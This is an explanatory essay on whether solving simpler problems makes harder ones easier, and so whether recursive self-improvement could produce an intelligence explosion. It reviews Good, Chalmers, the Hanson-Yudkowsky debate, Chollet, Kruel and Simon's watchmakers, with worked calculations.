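# Does solving simpler problems make harder ones easier? The decomposability argument about an intelligence explosion

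## What the argument claims and what depends on it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. It would come from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system's gains make it, or its successor, better at producing further gains. How fast this loop could run depends on chips, money and how long experiments take, but also on whether learning to solve some problems makes many others easier. Some people expect fast self-improvement partly because they think it does. They argue that hard problems consist of simpler problems that recur, so progress on one simpler problem helps with many harder ones. This is the decomposability argument. Critics reply that the parts of a hard problem interact and that the whole can have difficulties none of its parts has, so most gains do little for other problems.

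### Good's argument and the loop behind it

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put the idea forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. That date has passed, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

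As written, the argument covers a single step, from one machine to a better one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the chain that Good left implicit, in which a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. The chain can weaken at any step. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubt Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find and because the loop may run into a bottleneck, a part of the process that limits the whole however much the other parts improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sees the open question as how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much more ability a system gets by using its present ability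 to improve itself. If the returns are low, the gains shrink from round to round and die away, which he calls an intelligence fizzle.

Writers disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues list usages ranging from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord deliberately uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

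Even in the wide sense, the loop has to repeat. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a saver who buys a single bond. The bond adds to the saver's earnings, but later growth in those earnings doesn't raise the bond's value, so there is no loop. The gain must also improve the ability to make further gains. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system performs better within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

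The word "self" matters less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware, with no single program rewriting its own code. The latter paper cautions that changing one component does not necessarily improve the system's general ability to do research.

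"Intelligence explosion" has a strict sense and a loose sense. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses it for a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. The loose sense is more useful, because Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

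### Five premises

A subproblem is a part of a problem that one can state and solve on its own. An example is finding the shortest path through a network, which comes up in planning deliveries, routing data and laying out circuits. A programmer who has a good routine for it reuses it instead of writing another. The general form of the decomposability argument has five premises.

1. Hard problems consist of simpler parts.
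2. The same parts recur across problems.
3. Reusing a solved part costs less than solving it did.
4. Combining parts does not cost more than the reuse saves.
5. AI research itself consists of such parts.

If all five hold, solving some problems makes many others easier, including those in AI research. An AI system that gets better at ordinary work then also gets better at building its successor, which starts with more subproblems already solved.

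Critics who stress interdependence can accept that hard problems have parts and that the parts recur, but they deny premise 4. Interdependence is the degree to which the right solution to one part depends on how one solves the others. In a car, a lighter body changes which engine is best, and a different engine changes what the gearbox has to do. An engineer who starts with three excellent off-the-shelf components may therefore still have most of the work left to do. In severe cases premise 3 fails too, because adapting the old solution takes as much work as starting over.

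Difficulties that appear only in the whole problem count against premise 1, because the parts may exist, and even be easy, without adding up to the problem. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) presents the general idea from complexity science, known by the slogan "more is different". Systems with many components show higher-level properties, which scientists describe with a smaller set of new variables in place of the detailed mechanism. A traffic jam, for example, has its own length and speed, which are different from those of any car in it. The idea can also support the decomposability argument, since finding the right new variables may make the whole problem easier than its parts would be together. The paper connects intelligence with this ability to describe a system using fewer variables.

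A third objection is that premise 2 is false because parts mostly do not recur. In a discussion of research skills on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth recommends looking for subproblems that are a bottleneck for several problems. This advice is useful only if such subproblems are reasonably common, but it also implies that people have to search for them. If the parts of most fields are specific to those fields, a system must learn each field nearly from scratch, however good its solutions are elsewhere.

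One can accept the first four premises and still reject premise 5. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI advances quickly at certain kinds of optimisation while other kinds of algorithmic improvement lag behind and hold up the loop. They also mention that AI agents might help with some parts of the research process but not others, for example because they lack "taste".

Refuting the decomposability argument would not by itself show that gains stay local, because broad gains could occur without reusing parts. The post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes the hypothesis that some algorithms optimise well across all real-world domains without being composed of anything simpler. Improving such an algorithm should help in every domain. If general intelligence is instead an ensemble of special-purpose skills, improving one skill should help the others much less. A commenter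 in the thread *is general intelligence simple* describes an intermediate case, a system that creates special-purpose processes as it needs them. Making that system better at creating them would improve all the later ones.

### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer occurs when learning or solving one task improves performance on another. It is called near transfer when the tasks closely resemble each other and far transfer when they do not. Good's proposed "randomized chess" would test near transfer. The players shuffle the pieces on the back rank before the game, which gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions. This makes memorised openings useless but leaves the general principles of chess unchanged. A program that beats grandmasters with a stored opening trap would therefore lose its advantage, while one that had learned the principles would keep most of its advantage. If practice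 at chess made a program better at drafting contracts, that would be far transfer. Near and far transfer lie on a scale with no sharp border between them.

Similarity between tasks is only one dimension of transfer, and people in this debate often conflate three ways a system might use what it has learned. It might apply ability from one subject to another, such as from mathematics to law. It might progress from easy problems to hard ones within a subject. Or it might use general ability to do better AI research.

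Transfer across subjects depends mostly on premise 2, because it requires subjects such as law and mathematics to share parts. Transfer from easy to hard problems depends on premise 4, because a harder problem usually requires using more parts at once. A pupil can know how to do each step that a long proof uses and still be unable to write the proof. Evidence for one kind of transfer is only weak evidence for the other. For example, if a model trains on short mathematical puzzles and then does better on short programming puzzles, that isn't evidence that it will do better on projects that last a month.

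Good's argument depends specifically on transfer into AI research, which he obtained by defining his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. A real system that surpasses people at other tasks may not surpass them at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, stated the missing step as a "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Testing whether anything like this holds requires measurements that do not yet exist. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), current evaluations measure parts of the self-improvement loop but do not identify how a gain in AI research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

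The loop could also be strong while transfer across subjects is weak. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for optimising AI research and its benchmarks, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. AI systems might improve rapidly at the narrow capabilities and hardly at all at the broad ones. That would still be recursive self-improvement, but most other work would change little.

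### Fifty parts, five at a time

A small calculation shows how much turns on premise 4. Suppose that there are fifty parts in all and that every problem consists of five different ones. The number of problems is the number of ways to choose five things from fifty:

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,118,760

Suppose also that every solution costs the same to find and nothing to use again.

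If combining solutions takes no effort, solving the 50 parts is enough to solve all 2,118,760 problems. A solver with half the parts can do 53,130 problems, or 2.5% of the total, while solving the fiftieth part adds 211,876, a tenth of the total. Someone counting solved problems would therefore see progress accelerate even if the parts were solved at a steady rate.

If the parts interact in pairs, the solver must also reconcile each of the 1,225 pairs once before using it, which brings the total to 1,275 solutions. The fiftieth part now takes more work, because it adds forty-nine new pairs to reconcile, but it still makes a tenth of all problems solvable. If every triple needs its own reconciliation too, that adds 19,600 solutions, and sets of four would add another 230,300. If each set of five behaves in its own way, the solver has to work out all 2,118,760 problems separately, and knowing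 the parts doesn't reduce that work.

| What the solver must work out | Solutions in all | Problems per solution (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Single parts | 50 | 42,375 |
| Parts and pairs | 1,275 | 1,662 |
| Parts, pairs and triples | 20,875 | 101 |
| Parts, pairs, triples and fours | 251,175 | 8 |
| Every set of five | 2,118,760 | 1 |

The saving from low-order interaction grows with the number of parts. Going from fifty parts to a hundred multiplies the number of problems by about 36, but the number of pairs by only about 4 and triples by about 8.

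The example favours the decomposability argument in two ways. The solver is given the right decomposition of every problem, and every part recurs in a tenth of all problems. If no part ever recurred, the same problems would contain 10,593,800 different parts, and it would not help that combining them took no effort.

In another respect, the example overstates the work required, because it treats every pair as a separate problem. Pairs often fall into classes. Good observed that a person who has never seen the words "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they belong together as "bus" and "fare" do, because a ferry and a bus are both vehicles. Interactions may also stay mostly inside groups, which Herbert Simon called near-decomposability. If the fifty parts fall into five groups of ten, and only pairs within a group need reconciling, the number of pairs drops from 1,225 to 225.

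Good made a similar count for a vocabulary of 30,000 words and got 450 million pairs, too many to list in readily accessible form on an ordinary machine of his day. He held that high-order interactions "can generally be ignored", but he was discussing how a brain or a machine recalls a word, not how it solves a problem. He based this on the practice of statisticians, who, he remarked, nearly always believe "or hope" that such interactions will be negligible. It remains to be shown that they can be ignored in hard problems, including AI research. Both sides can agree that such problems have parts and that many of the parts recur, yet differ by a factor of forty thousand on how much that helps, because they disagree about how many parts interact at once.

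## The arguments made on each side

Late in 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed partly about what ability consists of. Yudkowsky thought that a few ideas help almost everywhere, while Hanson thought that ability is mostly a large stock of tools and details that each help a little.

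### Large insights and small ones

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described three ways in which steady effort can produce sudden progress. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. In a cycle, the same step repeats and feeds itself, as when neutrons from one splitting uranium atom split more atoms. An insight is a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". His main example is calculus. Evolution has occasionally produced something similar, such as the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It can make far more kinds of protein than when it first evolved, which made many later adaptations easier to evolve.

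An insight in this sense is a part that recurs across many problems, so it fits premises 2 and 3 of the decomposability argument. But Yudkowsky also described how a general insight might never arrive. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover almost every addition they encounter. General addition would then give them no advantage, so they never evolve it. Similarly, an AI system trained on enough separate tasks could score highly on all of them but learn little that helps with a new one.

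An insight also can't be made twice for double the gain. As Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody can repeat Newton's work and get a calculus twice as powerful. An intelligence explosion would need insights to lead repeatedly to further insights, and the existence of calculus doesn't show how often that happens. One commenter on the post complained that Yudkowsky had not said where Hanson's reasoning failed, and another that he had no mathematical or physical model to quantify his prediction.

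Hanson began his argument with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

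An example with invented figures shows where Hanson and Yudkowsky differ. Suppose a tool requires three large insights that take 100 days each and 3,000 small ones that take a day each, for a total of 3,300 days. Someone who gives the builders all three large insights saves them 300 days, or 9%, which is roughly how Hanson sees Engelbart's contribution. But if the large insights also halve the time each small one takes, they save 1,800 days, or 55%. Yudkowsky's definition of an insight is about this second effect. He and Hanson could therefore agree on how many insights a tool requires and still disagree about how much time the large ones save.

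Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because better software did not change the brains of the people who used it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he made the same point about all of history, arguing that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve its hardware and algorithms. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's team as a test of self-improving AI, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about details, because a faster thinker may still have to work out thousands of them one at a time.

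Hanson held to his view in a later interview with the research group AI Impacts. He said he expects intelligence to be more like organisms and industries, which progress through many little things, than like academic fields, which often reduce to simple essences. He added that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his mind.

Language models provide some support for both sides. OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in many small ways. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple neural-network design, and the small improvements might have helped much less without it. Yudkowsky's account would be seriously undermined if each supposed insight turned out to help in only one field, or to help in new fields only after years of extra work in each.

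### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

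1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other such systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them.

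Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people could copy the workings of a brain in a computer, or could repeat artificially what evolution did. His argument for the second premise relies on methods that people can easily extend. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily extend it to produce a more intelligent child. After machine learning produces a system, however, engineers can usually improve the algorithm or train for longer.

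The third premise applies Good's argument to each successive generation. Chalmers adds that every system must exceed its designer by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own designer. He therefore needs the proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability keeps pace with intelligence.

If every system is 10% more capable than its designer, the forty-ninth generation passes 100 times the starting capability. Chalmers also considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Capability in that series never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. The computer scientist Drew McDermott later raised the same worry about shrinking steps. The result also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to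 match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

#### The ability that improves itself and the abilities people care about

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers restates the argument for them using two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. Skill at programming might be an example. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as skill at science. If such a G exists and H increases with it, both explode.

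The assumed correlation between G and H is the same as the transfer premise. Chalmers's argument requires that gains in designing AI systems bring gains in other work. The proportionality thesis requires transfer in the other direction, from other work to AI research. Chalmers accepts that neither transfer is obvious, and that abilities that go together in people may not do so in artificial systems.

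Chalmers requires only a loose link between G and H, in which a large enough increase in G always produces some further increase in H. Suppose G is a system's skill at designing AI, H is its skill in medicine, and H rises by one point each time G doubles. This satisfies the condition, because medical skill keeps rising as long as design skill does. But going from 10 points to 20 in medicine takes a thousandfold increase in design skill. At 10% per generation, that takes seventy-three generations, while design skill doubles in eight. So the argument could be sound even if medicine improved slowly during an explosion in AI design.

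Even if G and H are hardly linked, Chalmers argues, a system that is bad at medicine might still be good at building medical systems. This is plausible up to a point, since the engineers who build chess programs often play worse than their programs. But whoever builds a medical system also needs medical data and a way to check the results. If each field needs different data and different checks, design skill will carry over less well than Chalmers hopes.

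#### His obstacles

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles into three kinds. Structural obstacles would prevent any useful ability from amplifying itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the returns might diminish as in the shrinking series. Correlation obstacles would mean that the self-amplifying ability had little effect on other abilities. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, and he thinks they are the most serious, especially a lack of motivation to build the next system.

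Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. His main reply is that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average one, but he helped produce the computer, while the average person designs nothing comparable. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability, however, because Turing had his predecessors' mathematics to work with and most people never try to design a computer. Chalmers also considers the worry that small improvements might lead to a dead end. He replies that a designer, unlike evolution, can skip over poor designs and go straight to a distant good one.

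*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) repeats an audience member's parody of Good's argument, offered at Berkeley. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers, could produce still better teachers and start a "teaching explosion", which no one expects. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the pupils' brains limit what they can learn. Those are reasons why a proportionality thesis fails for teaching. The parody therefore shows that Good's reasoning does not support an intelligence explosion without independent grounds for the thesis in the case of AI.

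Few people have examined the proportionality thesis directly. Replying to twenty-six commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on the thesis, which he called the key issue. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers's and Nick Bostrom's defences of that hypothesis rest on poorly supported growth assumptions. A direct test of the proportionality thesis would follow several generations of AI systems, keep the research budget fixed and measure how much each generation adds to the next. Shrinking gains would count against the thesis. If the systems kept getting better at AI design but not at other work, the thesis could stand, but the correlation between the two kinds of skill would fail.

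### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put Chalmers's question in terms of a single number. The multiplication factor of a pile of uranium, k, is roughly the number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made reaction to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky used k to sort the positions people take on AI, without claiming that AI works like uranium or that anyone could calculate k for an AI system. He also asked each side to say which historical facts would refute its position. The last column below is one way of doing so.

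| Position | Main reason for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle (k below 1) | Each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power | Equal additions of computing power keep bringing equal gains |
| Combustion (k just above 1) | Clever people have reinvested their gains for decades, and the world economy has grown only at a roughly steady rate | One AI project improves far faster than the economy around it |
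| Explosion (k well above 1) | Human evolution did not slow down as brains improved, although nobody could reinvest in brains | AI systems do most AI research, and progress is no faster than before |

A simple calculation shows how an intelligence explosion could fizzle. Suppose the return on a piece of work is its logarithm to base 10. A system that puts in 1,000 units of work gets 3 units back. If it adds those 3 units to the original 1,000, its return rises to 3.0013. Adding 3.0013 units instead of 3 gives the same return to four decimal places.

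Yudkowsky used the fossil record to argue for an explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need more and more effort for each gain. The best reply is in *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 post by John Maxwell. Brains became larger, may have become better connected, and got more energy once people cooked their food, and each of these changes could have made the others more valuable. An AI system that can only rewrite its software has fewer things to improve, so human evolution is weak evidence of how hard that one kind of improvement is.

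### Unlike subtasks and unlike tasks

*Why AI may not foom* also raises the difficulty that a single task may contain many different subtasks. A programmer who adds a feature has to choose it, recall how the existing code works, compare ways of adding it, write the code, test it and find the bugs. Looking through old code might take 5% of the time, so even a perfect tool for that would leave nearly all the work to do. Maxwell thinks intelligence may also be spread over many modules, nearly all of which must improve before the whole gets much better.

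The other difficulty arises when one system has to serve many unlike tasks. Maxwell's example is the compiler, the software that translates what programmers write into instructions for a chip. A compiler has to handle every program it is given, and a trick that speeds up one program may do nothing for the next. According to figures Maxwell cites, compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs run 3.3 times faster if they mainly worked with whole numbers, and 8.1 times faster if they mainly worked with decimals. That is about 4% and 7% a year, compared with about 41% a year for chips whose speed doubles every two years.

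These difficulties threaten different premises. When the subtasks differ, solving one does little for the whole, even if the parts are perfectly reusable, whereas when the tasks differ, the parts don't recur often enough. A system could have either problem without the other. A chess program serves one task, but its makers still have to improve both its search for moves and its evaluation of positions. A dictionary does one simple thing for readers with thousands of different purposes.

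The best reply to the argument about subtasks is that different subtasks can depend on the same ability. Nearly everything on the programmer's list is thinking, so a faster or smarter thinker would do nearly all of it better at once. The exception is waiting for tests to run. An experimenter could check this by giving programmers a better AI model and timing each subtask separately. If only one or two subtasks got faster, the result would favor Maxwell's side.

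The compiler figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Compiler research might have moved slowly because programs vary so much, but Maxwell himself offered this only as a possible cause. There may also have been little left to gain, since a compiler can't make a program faster than its instructions allow. One could test which explanation is right by tuning a compiler for a single program. If variety holds compilers back, the tuned compiler should do far better on that program than a general one.

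### Discoveries that grow further apart

Alexander Kruel raised a different objection in 2011. Solving one problem may well make others easier, but the next important discovery may also lie further away. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he compared intelligence to a searchlight that has to find things nobody knows to look for. An explosion would require each increase in intelligence to extend the light's reach by more than the distance to the next discovery grows, and he saw no reason to assume that this happens.

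Discoveries come faster over time only if researchers' speed grows faster than the work each new discovery requires. Suppose each discovery lets a researcher work 10% faster. If each discovery takes 5% more work than the last, then after twenty discoveries the next takes about two-fifths as long as the first. If each takes 20% more work, the next takes nearly six times as long. Every discovery helps the researcher in both cases, so evidence that learning one thing helps with another doesn't show which case we are in.

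Kruel also doubted that anyone could build general ability out of narrow abilities. Expert systems (programs for a single specialised job) can outperform people at those jobs, but he saw no guarantee that anyone could combine them into one agent that works well. This objection to premise 4 is separate from his point about distance, because someone could make every discovery on schedule and still be unable to fit the results together.

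A commenter on the post suggested a mechanism for the growing distance. Laying out a circuit and managing a computer's memory both involve problems that no known method always solves quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists. On the hardest cases, known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The same commenter also gave the best reply, that the cases engineers meet may be regular enough to solve quickly. Another commenter pointed out that hardware and software had improved quickly for a long time. That doesn't refute Kruel, because the number of people and the money involved also grew. Kruel is wrong about a field if a constant amount of research effort there brings discoveries at a steady or rising rate.

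To support his argument, he asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017 and beat the best conventional chess program. Its success removes his example of something learning programs could not do, but it does not show how far apart discoveries about AI are.

### Whether intelligence belongs to its situation

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that general intelligence does not exist and that each mind is specialized for its own way of life. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He concluded that improving the brain alone would achieve little, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Yudkowsky answered him passage by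 passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

Chollet's most abstract evidence is the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most possible problems have no pattern in them, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. It is ideal for a coin with that bias and hopeless for any other. Laplace's rule instead learns from what it has seen: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

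(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If 70 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 71/1,002, or about 7%. It therefore does well on any coin with a fixed bias, but it misses other patterns. When heads and tails strictly alternate, its estimate stays close to 50%, whereas a person soon learns to predict the next flip. In this sense, a person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule, although none of them beats chance on average across all possible sequences.

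The coin illustration also applies to the octopus example. A brain with a strong expectation about its body might be like the fixed rule, which can never learn anything else, or like Laplace's rule with some flips already in its memory. If Laplace's rule starts as though it had seen 72 heads and 26 tails, it initially gives heads a probability of 73%. After 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads on 7% of them, that probability is down to 13% and still falling. This kind of specialisation delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Chollet's examples don't show which kind human brains have.

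The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a broadly capable AI system, but the coin example doesn't support the decomposability argument either. Laplace's rule can learn the bias of any coin, but it has to start again with each new one. Likewise, a system that can learn many fields may get no help in one from what it has learned in another.

AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky's main empirical example, leaves the same gap. In three days, the program learned Go from scratch by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. This refutes the idea that the abilities of the best people, or of a whole civilisation, set a limit for machines. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, and AlphaGo Zero's skill was useless for anything except Go. AlphaZero later used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained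 separately for each, so its skill at one game did not carry over to the others.

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, the cleverest people would solve problems that nobody else can and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all much alike, so the cleverest person doesn't show what a very different mind could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, so evolution could hardly build a complicated ability that only a few people have. A larger group also doesn't always beat a better brain. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online.

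Chollet wrote that the AI systems of 2017 were highly specialised, which was true of his examples, programs that play Go or classify images. A single language model can now write code, do mathematics and draft contracts, so the specialisation of AI systems no longer supports his argument. But these models were trained on all three tasks, and their range alone doesn't show that skill at one improved the others.

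He also wrote that, in practice, systems that improve themselves progress only linearly or level off. Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially, which is correct and refutes the general claim. But k just above 1 would produce exponential growth at a constant rate, so this growth doesn't support an explosion.

Chollet's view would be wrong if a system could enter a field unlike anything in its training and become good at it with much less practice than a beginner needs. If every new field took as much practice as the last, regardless of what the system already knew, Chollet would still be right that gains stay local, even though Yudkowsky would be right about the theorem.

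### Two models of growth

Chollet and Yudkowsky also differ over what drives progress in general. Yudkowsky, like Good, is close to a model in which the mental ability of individual minds is both the main driver of progress and the main bottleneck. On this model, once AI systems surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, progress speeds up until the economy doubles in months or weeks. Chollet, like the technologist Ramez Naam, is close to a model in which progress depends on a large network of tools, factories, power supplies and institutions, and minds are one bottleneck among many. On this model, AI that surpasses people helps growth continue, but other bottlenecks keep growth near its present course.

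Hanson doesn't fit either side. He thinks progress comes from many small things, but Yudkowsky cites his prediction that an economy with machine workers would double in between a month and a year. In Hanson's calculation, growth is fast because such workers are cheap to copy, and none of them needs to become cleverer. So someone can reject the decomposability argument and still expect very fast growth.

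History gives the second model some support. People had brains at least as large as ours 20,000 years ago, when technology hardly changed from one century to the next. Since then, the stock of tools and knowledge has grown. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since the middle of the twentieth century, and they now do much of the work of designing other machines. Yet world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, which raised the economy's doubling time from about fourteen years to about twenty-three.

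Supporters of the first model can reply that AI systems must have a particular set of abilities together, such as planning and programming, and that arithmetic was never the bottleneck. The example of the fifty parts shows how this could happen, since the last part makes a tenth of all the problems solvable. But supporters can use this reply to explain away any amount of slow growth unless they name the abilities beforehand. If they do, and AI systems then surpass people at all of them for some years without any rise in growth, the first model is wrong. The second model would be wrong if growth rose sharply after an advance in software alone, while the world's factories and power stations were still much the same.

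## How interaction between parts slows improvement

Hanson counted the small insights that a tool needs, and Maxwell counted the subtasks in a job. But how hard something is to improve also depends on how strongly its parts affect each other. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave an early explanation of why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), arguing that complex things usually consist of smaller stable parts and would take far longer to arise otherwise.

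### The two watchmakers

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he answers a call he loses everything he has put together on that watch. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch, so he loses only the assembly he is working on.

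Suppose there is a 1% chance of a phone call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Simon combines three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes than Hora.

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small blocks, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
3. Tempus finishes about 44 of every million assemblies he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten, a ratio of about 20,000.

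Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives roughly 3,600, and Simon puts the answer at about 4,000.

One can also calculate the answer exactly. Let q be the chance of adding a part without a call, here 0.99, and let E(n) be the average number of steps it takes to complete an assembly of n parts. The watchmaker first has to reach n − 1 parts and then take one more step, and with probability 1 − q he has to start again:

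E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(n)

Since E(0) is zero, this works out to

E(n) = (q^−n − 1) / (1 − q)

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, that is about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, with n = 10, it is 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,200 for all 111. Tempus therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as long as Hora, half of Simon's figure. The difference comes from the second ratio, where Simon in effect counted 5 steps for each of Hora's attempts. Hora loses five parts when a call interrupts him, but nine in ten of his attempts run to the end and take all ten steps, so his average attempt takes 9.6.

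Simon warned against taking his number seriously, and it depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, taking 1,000 steps to Hora's 1,110. Stable blocks help when a builder would otherwise lose a lot of work.

Finished blocks also have to stay intact when the builder joins them. Suppose a failed join breaks everything in Hora's current assembly, including the finished blocks, back into loose parts. The table gives his average number of steps per watch if the phone still rings as before while he builds the smallest blocks.

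| Chance that a join fails | Hora's steps per watch |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,304 |
| 10% | 4,057 |
| 50% | 48 million |

Stable intermediate results save work only if later steps rarely undo them. If one join in ten fails, Hora is still more than 500 times faster than Tempus. If one in two fails, he needs about twenty times as many steps as Tempus, even though each small block is as easy to build as before. In engineering, the equivalent of a failed join is a new component that forces people to redo finished ones.

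### Knowing when a part is right

Simon applied the same idea to solving problems. A partial result works like a stable block if the solver can recognise it as progress. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500.

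The number of attempts he saves depends on how many dials he has to get right before he hears a click. If the safe clicks only when both dials of a pair are right, he needs about 25,000 attempts. If it clicks only when five dials are right, he needs about ten billion. The safe has ten dials in both cases, but the smallest group he can check separately grows from two dials to five.

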